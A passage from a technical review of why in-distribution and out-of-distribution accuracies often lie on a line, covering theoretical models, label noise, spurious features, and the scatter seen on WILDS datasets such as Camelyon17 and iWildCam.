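Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. In *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (2022), LeJeune, Liu and Heckel proved that ID and OOD error rise and fall together in a related setting, whatever the training-set size or the strength of the penalty on large weights. Their result is exact only as the dimension approaches infinity, and it guarantees only a rising curve, whereas Miller and colleagues get a straight line. In *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* (2025), Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter point out that when the shift only rescales the mean or the noise, every linear classifier lies exactly on the line, even if the noise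 is not isotropic. If the shift changes the direction of the mean or the shape of the noise, the line holds only under extra conditions.

### What breaks the line in this model

The theorem requires weights that do not depend on $\Delta$. Any classifier trained only on ID data satisfies this, because those data contain no information about the shift. Pretraining on other data can make the weights depend on $\Delta$. To simulate this, Miller and colleagues added 0, 50 or 100 training examples from a third distribution whose mean was also displaced towards $\Delta$. The extra examples raised OOD accuracy and lowered ID accuracy, and the classifiers roughly followed a different line for each number of added examples.

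Very little information about the shift is enough to move a classifier off the line. With the simulation's settings, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy whose weights have a cosine of only 0.03 with $\Delta$ would have 91.5% OOD accuracy, compared with 81.5% on the line. In this model, pretraining therefore gives effective robustness only if the pretraining data contained information about the particular shift. The separate lines for pretrained and untrained starting weights on iWildCam look like this effect, but nobody has shown that they arise in this way.

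The line also breaks if someone chooses the shift to hurt a particular classifier. Miller and colleagues picked one trained classifier and moved the class means directly against its weights, using a vector only 3% as long as the random one. By the formula in step 2, a targeted classifier with 90% ID accuracy would have 66.4% OOD accuracy.

Tiny malicious changes to images are a real example. On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks have 0–10% accuracy under a standard attack, while a network trained to resist it can have about 65% and still classify 91% of unaltered images correctly, so no single line fits both kinds of network. WILDS involves at most a mild form of such selection, because its designers favoured harmful shifts but did not aim them at a particular classifier.

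The third change concerns the shape of the noise. Suppose that the ID noise is strong in some directions and weak in others, which a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes, and that the new data have extra noise of equal strength in every direction. A classifier's probit accuracy then shrinks by the factor

$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{\sigma'^2\|\theta\|^2}{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}},$$

where $\sigma'^2$ is now the variance of the added noise. This factor depends on $\theta$, so different classifiers have different slopes.

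In Miller and colleagues' simulation, 490 of the 500 coordinates had noise variance 0.5, the other 10 had only 0.005, and the shift added 0.125 to the variance of each. This multiplies the noise variance by 26 for a classifier that uses only the low-noise coordinates, but raises it by just 25% for one that uses only the others. If both have 90% ID accuracy, their OOD accuracies are 59.9% and 87.4%. Penalising the sum of squared weights discourages heavy reliance on the low-noise coordinates, and the best OOD classifiers in the simulation had a strong penalty. If the noise instead grew by the same factor in every direction, the line would remain.

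### A check with noisy photos

Miller and colleagues tested the prediction about noise shape by adding two kinds of noise to the CIFAR-10 test photos. Isotropic noise changes each pixel value independently. Matched noise has the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 photos, in which nearby pixels tend to vary together. For the same collection of models and a similar amount of noise, the $R^2$ was 0.44 with isotropic noise and 0.93 with matched noise.

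This supports the simple model, since its prediction led to a new experiment that came out as expected. But it is only one experiment on one dataset, and the line fits less tightly ($R^2$ of 0.93) than the line for CIFAR-10 photos with artificial fog ($R^2$ of 0.99). The model also does not explain why the same kinds of image corruption gave tighter lines on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

Results from Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter suggest that the shape of the noise in a network's features matters more than its shape in the pixels. They trained linear probes on a CLIP model, and the probes' accuracies had an $R^2$ of 0.93 under a standard Gaussian noise corruption of CIFAR-10. Their models were different, so this value is not strictly comparable with 0.44.

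Neither group compared covariances on WILDS images. One could compute a network's features for the old and new hospitals of Camelyon17, or the old and new cameras of iWildCam, and check whether the two covariance matrices differ by more than a constant factor.

### Models that make similar mistakes

In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) start from the fact that image classifiers tend to get the same images right. They make no assumption about the shape of the data.

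Suppose that three models classify 60%, 70% and 80% of ID images correctly, and that each model correctly classifies every image that a weaker one does. Mania and Sra call such models ordered. The images then fall into four groups: 60% that all three models get right, 10% that only the two better models get right, 10% that only the best model gets right, and 20% that none of them gets right. Moving to OOD data changes the sizes of the groups. If both 10% groups shrink to 8%, the models still lie on a straight line. But suppose that the group all three get right shrinks to 50%, the group only the two better models get right grows to 40%, and the group only the best gets right vanishes. The OOD accuracies are then 50%, 90% and 90%, and the middle model is 20 points above the line through the other two.

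Similar mistakes are therefore not enough, and the shift must also be moderate. To define this, take any three models and a set $A$ of examples that some of them get right and the others get wrong. Writing $P$ for the ID probability and $Q$ for the OOD probability, Mania and Sra require that

$$(1 - \delta_1)P(A) - \nu_1 \le Q(A) \le (1 + \delta_2)P(A) + \nu_2.$$

The examples that all three get right, or all three get wrong, can change freely, because they move all three points up or down together. For ordered models with $\nu_1 = \nu_2 = 0$, the middle model's distance from the line through the other two is at most

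$$\frac{\delta_1 + \delta_2}{2}\cdot\frac{2 g_1 g_2}{g_1 + g_2},$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gaps in ID accuracy between neighbouring models.

For 66 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, Mania and Sra found that the condition holds with $\delta_2 = 0.38$, $\delta_1 = 0.31$, and small allowances $\nu_2 = 0.008$ and $\nu_1 = 0.005$. With these values, ordered models with 60%, 70% and 80% ID accuracy can be at most 5.5 percentage points off the line. Real models are only roughly ordered. The weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong on fewer than 5% of images in 76% of the pairs, and on fewer than 9% in every pair. If we allow for 5% of such images, the three models lie within 4.2 percentage points of the best line. If the models instead made their mistakes independently, a shift of the same size could put the middle model 16.3 percentage points off.

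The guarantee allows much larger deviations from the probit line than those observed, which were at most about one point among those 66 models. Mania and Sra also found that two straight segments in raw percentages fit almost as well as the probit line ($R^2$ of 0.997 and 0.998), so the good probit fit does not by itself support the Gaussian model.

Their condition can also fail where a line exists. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 and a later replica of its test set do line up, but the required $\delta_2$ was 1.7, which is too large for a useful guarantee unless one exempts rare events. They don't know why models make such similar mistakes. They guess that CLIP makes different mistakes from earlier models and so does not have to follow the earlier models' line, but they did not test this.

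Mania and Sra did not use WILDS data, but their condition would be fairly easy to check on WILDS because it requires only a record of which test images each model got right.

### Noisy labels and nuisance features

All of these accounts describe when a rising line should appear. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) look for conditions under which better ID accuracy goes with worse OOD accuracy. They divide the input features into signal features, which determine the true label, and nuisance features, which are irrelevant to it. The shift affects only the nuisance features.

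Label noise matters because large models can fit their training set perfectly, including its wrong labels. The signal features don't predict these wrong labels, so the model must put weight on nuisance features to memorise them. These weights do little harm on ID data. But the nuisance features shift in the new domain, and if they shift against the weights, the model's score for the correct answer drops.

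Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the damage for linear classifiers. Suppose that $k$ nuisance features have weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size, that the shift pushes each of them against its weight by $c$ on average with random spread $s$, and that no score exceeds $m$. If $m$ is at most $\tau c k$, a correct positive answer becomes wrong with probability at least

$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{k\,(\tau c - m/k)^2}{2 s^2 M^2}\right).$$

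As an invented example, suppose every nuisance weight is 0.1, with $c = 0.5$, $s = 1$ and $m = 1$. The bound is 11.8% with 25 nuisance weights and more than 99.9% with 100. This is why more data can reduce OOD accuracy. In simulations with one signal feature and 299 nuisance features, larger training sets with noisy labels contained more wrong labels to memorise. ID accuracy rose with training set size while OOD accuracy fell. Without label noise, both rose.

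This result requires the shift to push against the weights, whereas the shift in Theorem 1 has a random direction. When Sanyal and colleagues varied the angle in their simulation, the trend was negative if the shift was within 45 degrees of the direction that hurts the classifier most, and it became positive as the angle approached 90 degrees. A random direction in 300 dimensions is typically within a few degrees of perpendicular to that direction. Label noise alone should therefore not break the line, and the ID–OOD relationship that LeJeune, Liu and Heckel proved does not depend on the level of label noise.

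Spurious correlations can produce a shift in a harmful direction, because a model learns to rely on a feature whose link to the label then weakens or reverses. Teney and colleagues earlier gave a small linear example in which spurious features affect ID and OOD error differently. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a benchmark suited to detecting reliance on such features should not show a strong rising line.

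Sanyal and colleagues' main experiment is also the most direct test of any of these theories on WILDS images. They used FMoW-CS, a 30-class version of FMoW whose training data have an artificial link between region and label, and added label noise with probability 0.5. They fine-tuned more than 400 networks pretrained on ImageNet and tested them on the original WILDS test set. Among networks that fitted the noisy training labels perfectly, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. The trend was positive among networks that fitted clean labels perfectly, and positive but weaker among networks that trained on noisy labels without fitting all of them, for example because the researchers stopped training early. Further experiments indicated that the negative trend also required the artificial link between region and label.

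The experiment shows that a negative trend is possible on satellite images, but only with a spurious correlation that the researchers added and far more label noise than a curated dataset is likely to have. The mislabelled frames in iWildCam are a milder, natural form of label noise. Miller and colleagues checked only the test photos for them, so it is unclear whether memorising wrong training labels contributes to the looser lines on that dataset.

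## Why do models trained on the Camelyon17 tissue slides scatter?

On Camelyon17, a model's accuracy at the training hospitals is a weak predictor of its accuracy at a new one. Miller and colleagues trained neural networks and random-feature models from random weights, with many different seeds. Among the models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance level) to 95%. A line fit to all the points had an $R^2$ of 0.40.

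The scatter has three main possible causes. The test hospital may supply too few independent slides. The training data may leave the model underspecified, so that models with equal ID accuracy differ in ways that only affect accuracy at other hospitals. Or there may be a trade-off, in which relying on certain features raises ID accuracy but lowers OOD accuracy. Choosing the model with the best ID accuracy would favor lower OOD accuracy under a trade-off, whereas under underspecification alone it would make no difference to OOD accuracy on average.

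### Seeds, stopping time and colour

Much of the scatter must come from lasting differences between kinds of model, such as their architecture, rather than from random seeds. Seeds do have a large effect at the fifth hospital, where Koh and colleagues' ten runs of one network had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Averaging ten runs should cut that noise to about 2 points, but when Miller and colleagues trained every model ten times and plotted the averages, the $R^2$ hardly changed.

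| How Miller and colleagues trained the models | $R^2$, single runs | $R^2$, averages of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| From random weights, to the end of training | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| The same, stopped at the best ID validation accuracy | Not reported | 0.77 |
| The same, stopped at the best accuracy at the fourth hospital | Not reported | 0.46 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned | 0.05 | 0.14 |
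| With random colour changes to the training patches | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Early stopping keeps the version of a model that scored best on validation data during training. Stopping on ID validation data made the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy much tighter, for reasons Miller and colleagues leave open. Stopping on data from the fourth hospital, the OOD validation set, helped far less.

Accuracy at the fourth hospital seems to be a poor predictor of accuracy at the fifth. Koh and colleagues' standard model averaged 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth, and its accuracy varied about twice as much between seeds at the fifth. The scanners may be part of the reason. According to the scanner list in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), the fourth hospital's scanner came from the same manufacturer as those at two of the training hospitals,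 while the fifth hospital's came from a manufacturer that no training hospital used.

Hospitals also differ in how they stain tissue with dyes before scanning it, and Koh and colleagues cite earlier work that found that staining was the main source of variation in these slides. Miller and colleagues tested this by randomly changing the colours of the training patches to imitate differences between hospitals. OOD accuracy rose considerably on average and the scatter shrank. This is the best evidence that colour causes much of the scatter, because the researchers changed only the colours used in training. But single runs still fluctuated widely. All these models also had fairly high ID accuracy, so it's unclear whether weaker models would follow the same tight trend.

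Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. If the pretrained models had similar ID accuracies, that alone would lower the $R^2$, but it would not explain why their OOD accuracies differed so much.

### Ten slides from the test hospital

The 85,054 test patches come from only ten of the dataset's 50 slides. Patches from one slide show the same piece of lymph node and went through the same staining and scanning. A model that handles one slide's colours poorly may therefore misclassify thousands of patches at once. Miller and colleagues suggest that this could make the measured accuracies unstable.

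A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this could matter. If $n$ patches come in groups of $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two patches of the same group in whether the model gets them right, the test set is worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent patches. With about 8,505 patches per slide and an invented $\rho$ of 0.05, the test set is worth about 200 patches. The standard error of an accuracy of 70% is then 3.2 points, compared with 0.16 if all the patches were independent.

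Every model is tested on the same ten slides, so a slide that is hard for all models lowers all the points together. The points scatter only if different models fail on different slides.

Miller and colleagues used a simulation to check whether this can happen. They took only the airplanes and cats from CIFAR-10 and from CIFAR-10.2, a later replica of it, and drew a small number of images per class from each. They then expanded each test set to 10,000 images by adding randomly distorted copies. A line fitted the models' accuracies poorly with one or two original images per class and much better with 100 or 500, with the $R^2$ rising from 0.66 to 0.94. Repetition in the training set weakened the fit much less. The $R^2$ was 0.89 even when all 50,000 training images were copies of two originals per class.

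So a test set with few independent examples can cause this kind of scatter, but the simulation doesn't show that it does so on Camelyon17. The simulation varied only the number of images, whereas Camelyon17 has few hospitals as well as few slides. With three training hospitals, a network has little chance to learn which colour differences to ignore, and the simulation didn't include this effect.

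A more direct check would be to compute each model's accuracy on each slide and see whether different models fail on different slides. WILDS records which slide each patch came from, so this would take little work. Adding more slides would be harder, because only the 50 slides in WILDS, out of 1,000 in the original collection, have tumour annotations.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) made the idea of underspecification widely known in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. In one experiment, they trained several copies of a medical imaging model that differed only in their random starting point, then tested them on images from a camera type absent from training. The copies differed more on these images than on the standard test set.

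The new-camera set had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, so some extra variation was expected. A statistical test indicated that the difference in size did not easily explain the result ($p = 0.007$). Small test sets are therefore less likely to be the only cause of scatter in medical imaging, although this experiment used a different task from Camelyon17.

Koh and colleagues' results on Camelyon17 fit this account. Some combinations of settings and seed did well both in and out of distribution, but the researchers could not reliably identify them from the training and validation data. In another experiment, they moved one of the ten slides from the new hospital's test set into the training set and tested on the other nine. Average accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, but the standard deviation between seeds also rose, from 6.3 to 9.8 points. *Rich Feature Construction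 for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022) also reports large differences between five seeds.

In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) looked for the source of this variation inside one of Koh and colleagues' trained networks. They retrained only its last layer, as in a linear probe. With ordinary training, the new classifiers had almost the same accuracy as the original, whatever the seed.

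They then trained several classifiers at once with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. The classifiers' accuracies spread widely above and below the original classifier's. They made different trade-offs between the fourth and fifth hospitals, and accuracy at neither hospital correlated with ID accuracy. The network had therefore learned features that would have helped at the new hospitals but that its original last layer did not use.

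Choosing among such classifiers requires some labels from the new hospital, but not many. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad found that accuracy on 1% of the test patches, fewer than 1,000, had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the test set. A small number of patches therefore seems to be enough, but we can't tell whether fewer slides would be, because the 1% came from the same ten slides as the rest of the test set.

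Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, divided a model's error in a new hospital into four parts:

1. The error on the training hospitals.
2. The extra error of the best linear classifier for the new hospital, fitted to that hospital's own labels. This is large if the network's features do not separate tumour from normal tissue there.
3. The extra error from requiring one linear classifier to serve both the old and the new hospitals.
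4. The extra error of the classifier that the network actually learned, which never saw the new hospital.

In the first epochs (passes through the training data), the fourth part was the largest at the test hospital. The network had useful features but the wrong classifier on top of them. As training continued, the features often became worse for the new hospitals, and how much worse varied a lot between epochs and seeds. A seed can therefore affect OOD accuracy through both the features a network learns and how its last layer uses them.

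They also took an existing ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet without labels, froze it, and trained only a linear classifier on top. This cut the error at the fifth hospital from 28.7% to 7.0%, and the error at the fourth from 16.4% to 9.7%. General image features and labels from the three training hospitals were therefore enough for good accuracy at the fifth. The contrast with Miller and colleagues' fine-tuned ImageNet networks suggests that fine-tuning can damage useful features, though the two experiments also differ in other ways.

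### Falling trends within a single network

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) argued in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that training on Camelyon17 favours the wrong models, because the model with the best ID accuracy is not the one with the best OOD accuracy. They call this misspecification and describe it as a stronger effect than underspecification.

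They started from ten of Koh and colleagues' DenseNet-121 networks, which differed only in their seed. They froze each network and retrained its last layer with ten new seeds, for between 1 and 10 epochs, which gave 1,000 classifiers. They also trained 24,000 more with a loss that makes classifiers differ:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_{x}\sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h).$$

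Here $h$ is the list of features the frozen network computes for patch $x$, and $g_i(h)$ is the highest class score of classifier $i$. The gradient $\nabla_h g_i$ measures how strongly each feature affects that score, and for a linear classifier it is a set of weights. The dot product is large when two classifiers put their weight on the same features, so the second term encourages them to use different ones. Teney and colleagues trained 24 classifiers together, with $\lambda = 10$.

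They then made a separate scatter plot for each of the ten networks. Among the ordinary classifiers, the retraining seed made little difference, but the number of epochs mattered. For nearly all the networks, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose.

The classifiers trained to differ covered a much wider range. In some networks they formed a rising trend followed by a falling one, as if OOD accuracy peaked and then dropped as the classifier fitted the training hospitals more closely. In other networks the pattern was unclear.

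Teney and colleagues argue that others missed this because of the models they compared. Earlier studies usually plot different architectures together, and these often behave alike. To show the effect, Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together, keeping only the ordinary classifiers trained for 10 epochs. The falling trends disappeared and the points formed a vertical line, as in Wenzel and colleagues' plot.

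This criticism fits Wenzel and colleagues better than Miller and colleagues, who covered a wide range of ID accuracies, many of them low, and tested intermediate versions of their models as well as the final ones. But they also combined many architectures and seeds in one plot, which can hide a falling trend within each network. If one network's accuracy at the new hospital ranges from 65% to 67% and another's from 85% to 87%, a two-point decline within each is hard to see next to the 20-point difference between them.

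### How a trade-off can arise

A small linear model shows how better ID accuracy can cost OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues consider a target $y$, a robust feature $x_{\text{inv}}$ and a spurious feature $x_{\text{spu}}$. With one feature of each kind, their model is

$$y = \gamma\,x_{\text{inv}} + \varepsilon, \qquad x_{\text{spu}} = y + \alpha_e\,\eta,$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are independent noise. The robust feature has the same relation to $y$ everywhere. The spurious feature is a noisy copy of $y$, and the amount of noise $\alpha_e$ depends on the domain $e$. They prove that giving a linear regression an extra spurious feature lowers its ID error, and that it raises the OOD error if $\alpha_e$ changes enough between domains.

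As an invented example, let $\gamma = 1$, let $x_{\text{inv}}$, $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ each have standard deviation 1, and let $\alpha_e$ be 0.5 in the training domain and 2 in the new one. A predictor that gives weight $w$ to the spurious feature and $1 - w$ to the robust one has a mean squared error of $(1-w)^2 + w^2\alpha_e^2$.

| Weight on the spurious feature | ID error | OOD error |
|---|---|---|
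| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 2.60 |

As the weight increases to 0.2, both the ID and OOD errors fall. Beyond 0.2, the OOD error rises while the ID error keeps falling until the weight reaches 0.8, which is where training on ID data leads. Some of the Camelyon17 plots show the same pattern, with OOD accuracy rising and then falling.

The size of the shift matters. If $\alpha_e$ were 1 in the new domain, the predictor with a weight of 0.8 would have an OOD error of 0.68 and would still do better than the one that doesn't use the spurious feature. On Camelyon17, the spurious feature might be some aspect of colour that correlates with tumours at the training hospitals, but nobody has identified it.

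### Five other datasets

Teney and colleagues looked for the same pattern in five other datasets and found it, to different degrees, in four. This time they trained standard models without the loss that makes classifiers differ. They used ten seeds and several common methods, such as rebalancing the classes, and plotted the accuracies after every epoch.

- **WildTime-arXiv** (sorting abstracts of scientific papers into 172 categories, with test papers from a different period) showed a clear trade-off, both between epochs and between methods.
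- **Waterbirds** (classifying birds on artificial backgrounds, where the usual link between bird and background is reversed at test time) showed a falling trend for linear probes and for fine-tuned networks.
- **CivilComments** showed a clear trade-off when they fine-tuned a small language model, and almost none when they trained only a linear classifier on its frozen features.
- **WildTime-Yearbook** (classifying portraits from school yearbooks as male or female, with test photos from a different period) showed a mostly rising trend, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models.
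- **WildTime-MIMIC-Readmission** (predicting whether a patient will soon return to hospital) showed a mostly rising trend.

These results support the claim that falling trends occur outside Camelyon17, but those on Waterbirds and arXiv are less surprising than they look. Waterbirds is a synthetic dataset whose designers built in a spurious correlation. On arXiv, some of the methods adjust a model for a change in how common each category is, which can be expected to reduce accuracy on data with the original proportions.

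The CivilComments result is relevant to WILDS, but it covers many epochs and seeds of one small language model, so it does not show whether different models would fall on a line.

### How large is the trade-off?

Ordinary classifiers built on the same network differ little in accuracy. In Teney and colleagues' results for the fourth hospital, the axes of each enlarged plot cover only about two percentage points of ID accuracy and two of OOD accuracy. Differences between networks are larger. At the fourth hospital, one network's classifiers score about 79–81% and another's about 87–89%, though both have ID accuracies of 96–98%.

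Comparing the ten networks with one another also shows no sign of a trade-off between ID accuracy and accuracy at the fourth hospital. The network with the lowest ID accuracy, about 94–96%, reached only 81–83% at the fourth hospital, slightly below the average. The trade-off within networks therefore explains little of the scatter between them, and underspecification remains the better description.

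The 1,000 ordinary classifiers are also weaker evidence than 1,000 independent ones would be, because they come from ten networks with the same architecture, and classifiers that share a network are nearly identical. The number of independent observations is closer to ten.

But a two-point range in ID accuracy matters near the top of the scale. If Camelyon17 models fell on a line with the same slope as FMoW's, raising ID accuracy from 96% to 98% would raise OOD accuracy from 80% to about 87%. Teney and colleagues instead found a slight decline. Training the last layer longer to gain ID accuracy therefore doesn't improve accuracy at the new hospital and may slightly reduce it.

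The trade-off is larger among the classifiers trained to differ, but ordinary training does not produce such classifiers, and there is no evidence that whole networks would behave the same way. Teney and colleagues did not try the loss on whole networks because it takes too much computation.

They also say that it's hard to estimate how common falling trends are, and that the best methods on Camelyon17, which add knowledge about the task, exceed both the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy in their experiments. The trade-off therefore depends on the network and how it is trained, and better features can improve both accuracies at once. Galstyan and colleagues' result with frozen ImageNet features also suggests this, though their error figures don't show whether that classifier lost any ID accuracy.

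Their strongest argument is that a study that keeps only the models with the best ID accuracy cannot find a trade-off, because it has discarded the models that would reveal one. This holds even if the trade-off on Camelyon17 is small. Miller's and Wenzel's groups do not seem to have published a reply.

The two explanations also overlap. *Predicting is not Understanding* used frozen features from the same set of networks, found no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, and called this underspecification. A year later, Teney and colleagues plotted the networks separately, varied the training time and found falling trends. Both results can be true, because networks with different seeds may rely on spurious features to different degrees, and each may then rely on them slightly more as its last layer trains for longer.

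### Work from 2025 and 2026

There seems to be no study from 2025 or 2026 that measures how much results on Camelyon17 vary with the random seed. The closest is *Nanopath* (2026), which concerns networks pretrained on tissue slides. It trained two versions of its model with three seeds each and measured a combined score over several pathology tasks. The standard deviations across seeds were 0.0023 and 0.0004, on scores of about 0.62 and 0.65.

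These differences are much smaller than the 6.4 points on Camelyon17, but the numbers aren't comparable, because a combined score averages out variation in individual tasks and the developers kept the data splits and the randomness of the final classifiers fixed. The result suggests that pretraining on slides can be stable across seeds, but it doesn't show that accuracy at one unfamiliar hospital would be stable too.

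*Evidence Field for Histopathology* (2026) uses the same training hospitals as WILDS, but its ID test set contains only patients who are absent from the training set. In WILDS, the ID patches come from the training slides, so a network can score well by recognising how those slides look. Separating the patients makes the ID score a better measure of accuracy on new patients at the same hospitals. Plotting OOD accuracy against this score would show whether the trend is missing on Camelyon17 partly because the ID test is too easy.

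## How far do the test split, the metric and averaging shape the trend?

An ID test set that is too similar to the training data can hide a trend between ID and OOD accuracy. iWildCam is the clearest example in WILDS because its maintainers split the same photos in two ways, and Miller and colleagues ran similar experiments on both splits.

### Two splits of the iWildCam photos

Version 1.0 of iWildCam split the photos from the training cameras at random between the training set and the ID test set. Some ID test photos therefore came from the same burst as a training photo and often showed the same animal in the same place. Version 2.0, released with WILDS 1.1, splits the photos by date. In both versions the OOD photos come from cameras absent from training, so the change affects only how researchers measure ID performance.

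On version 1.0, Miller and colleagues found a much weaker relationship between ID and OOD macro F1. The networks they fine-tuned from ImageNet weights formed a nearly vertical line, because their ID scores were all high and close together while their OOD scores varied widely. On version 2.0, the fine-tuned networks spread out along a rising line.

The researchers did not vary the split alone. For version 1.0, they also used smaller images (224 pixels across instead of 448), slightly different learning rates and numbers of epochs, and no filter for mislabelled frames. They are confident that the split is the main cause. That seems right, because the filter raised $R^2$ by only one or two hundredths on version 2.0, and changes in learning rate or training time moved models along the line on FMoW without making it vertical.

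A hypothetical example shows how duplicates can produce a vertical line. Suppose nine in ten ID test photos have a near-twin in the training set and a model gets all of these right from memory. A model that gets 40% of the remaining photos right then scores 94%, and one that gets 70% right scores 97%. A 30-point difference in skill becomes a 3-point difference in ID accuracy, which small differences in memorisation can hide. A model that remembers only 99% of the twins loses 0.9 points, as much as if its accuracy on the remaining photos fell by 9 points.

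A nearly vertical line is also useless as a baseline for effective robustness, because a tiny change in ID accuracy greatly changes the predicted OOD accuracy. Effective robustness on iWildCam is therefore meaningful only with the newer split.

Version 2.0 still contains some near-duplicates, mostly empty frames that one camera took at similar times of day. Miller and colleagues suggest studying whether these affect the trend. The near-duplicates probably matter less for macro F1 than for plain accuracy, because about a third of the photos are empty but "empty" is only one of 182 classes.

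### The error in macro F1

The points on version 2.0 still scatter more around their lines than those on FMoW, partly because of the metric. Suppose a species has 10 of the 42,791 photos in the OOD test set, and a model identifies all ten. If the model also mistakes ten other photos for that species, its precision for the species drops from 1 to 0.5 and its F1 score from 1 to 0.67, but those ten mistakes lower its overall accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points.

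Miller and colleagues estimated the error in macro F1 with a rule of thumb. For a class with $n_i$ test photos, they imagined a model that is right on exactly half of them and computed a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. They used half the width of that interval, $\delta_i$, as the margin of error for the class's F1 score. For $C$ classes, the interval for macro F1 is then

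$$\bar{f} \pm \frac{\bar{\delta}}{\sqrt{C}},$$

where $\bar{f}$ and $\bar{\delta}$ are the averages of the classes' F1 scores and margins.

The margin $\delta_i$ is 0.31 for a class with 10 photos and 0.03 for a class with 1,000. Suppose a test set has 50 species with 10 photos each and 50 with 1,000 each. The formula gives a margin of 1.7 points for macro F1, compared with at most about 0.4 points for plain accuracy on the same photos. About nine-tenths of the macro F1 margin comes from the rare species, which make up 1% of the photos.

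Each $\delta_i$ tends to be too large because the rule assumes the model is right half the time, which gives the widest margin for a proportion. But the rule also averages the margins before dividing by $\sqrt{C}$, which understates the error when classes differ in size. Combining independent errors in the usual way would give a margin of 2.2 points in the example, instead of 1.7. The errors are also not independent, because a photo of one species that a model assigns to another lowers the scores of both.

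A common alternative is the bootstrap, which recomputes a score on many random resamples of the test set. Miller and colleagues avoided it because resamples can omit whole classes, which biases macro F1. A species with only one test photo would be missing from about 37% of resamples.

Error in either score scatters the points around the line, but error in the ID score also flattens the fitted line, because an ordinary fit treats the ID scores as exact. If the error's standard deviation is one-third that of the models' true ID scores, the slope shrinks by about 10%. A group of much stronger models can then lie above the fitted line without being more robust. This could matter on iWildCam, where the ID test set has only 8,154 photos.

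Wrong labels cause little of the scatter, since removing the mislabelled empty frames from the test set hardly raised $R^2$. One likely reason is that good models label these frames empty, which the benchmark counts as a mistake, so removing the frames raises the scores of most good models together.

A metric that focuses on a small part of the data does not always weaken the linear trend. On FMoW, worst-region accuracy follows a linear trend about as closely as average accuracy does, presumably because even the smallest region has far more images than a rare species in iWildCam.

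### Searching for a subset where the trend reverses

OOD accuracy is an average over thousands of examples. It can rise with ID accuracy even if better models do worse on part of the test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such parts with a method called OODSelect, which works as follows:

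1. The researchers train many different models on the same ID data and measure each model's ID accuracy.
2. They test every model on every OOD example and record the results in a table, where $Z_{ij}$ is 1 if model $i$ gets example $j$ right and 0 if it doesn't.
3. They choose a subset size $S$ and give each OOD example a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the example is in the subset.
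4. They adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the subset as low as possible.

In the last step they minimise

$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\, \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}^{s}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2,$$

where both accuracies are on the probit scale and model $i$'s accuracy on the subset is $\sum_j Z_{ij}s_j / \sum_j s_j$ before the transform. The second term keeps the subset close to the chosen size. The correlation is Pearson's $r$, which runs from −1 to 1 and whose square is the $R^2$ of the fitted line.

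The researchers use 60% of the models to search for a subset, another 20% to choose the search settings, and the remaining 20% to measure the correlation they report. They treat any correlation between −0.3 and 0.3 as weak and recommend the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

The experiments cover two WILDS datasets, Camelyon17 and CivilComments, and several others. For comparison, the table includes chest X-rays, where the task is to detect any abnormal finding at a new hospital system, and PACS, where it is to recognise objects in sketches after training on photos, paintings and cartoons. A few extreme models affect the rank correlation less than they affect $r$.

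| OOD test set | $r$ on the full set (rank correlation) | Largest subset with $r \le -0.3$ | $r$ on that subset (rank correlation) | Largest subset with both at or below −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 (0.81) | 35,000 of 129,838 patches, 27% | −0.54 (−0.28) | 23% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 (0.48) | 60,000 of 146,722 patches, 41% | −0.62 (+0.28) | 10% |
| CivilComments | 0.98 (0.90) | 25,000 of 52,823 comments, 47% | −0.96 (−0.73) | 47% |
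| Chest X-rays | 0.85 (0.84) | 55,000 of 71,433 images, 77% | −0.46 (−0.32) | 77% |
| PACS | 0.81 (0.67) | 250 of 3,929 sketches, 6% | −0.30 (+0.35) | 0.5% |

Salaudeen and colleagues trained 710 text models, from BERT to GPT-2, and in the full-set result on CivilComments the models' average accuracies follow a tight line, with a correlation of 0.98. This is direct evidence for a trend that the agreement-based forecasts in *ODP-Bench* supported only indirectly. The result does not cover the worst-group score that WILDS reports.

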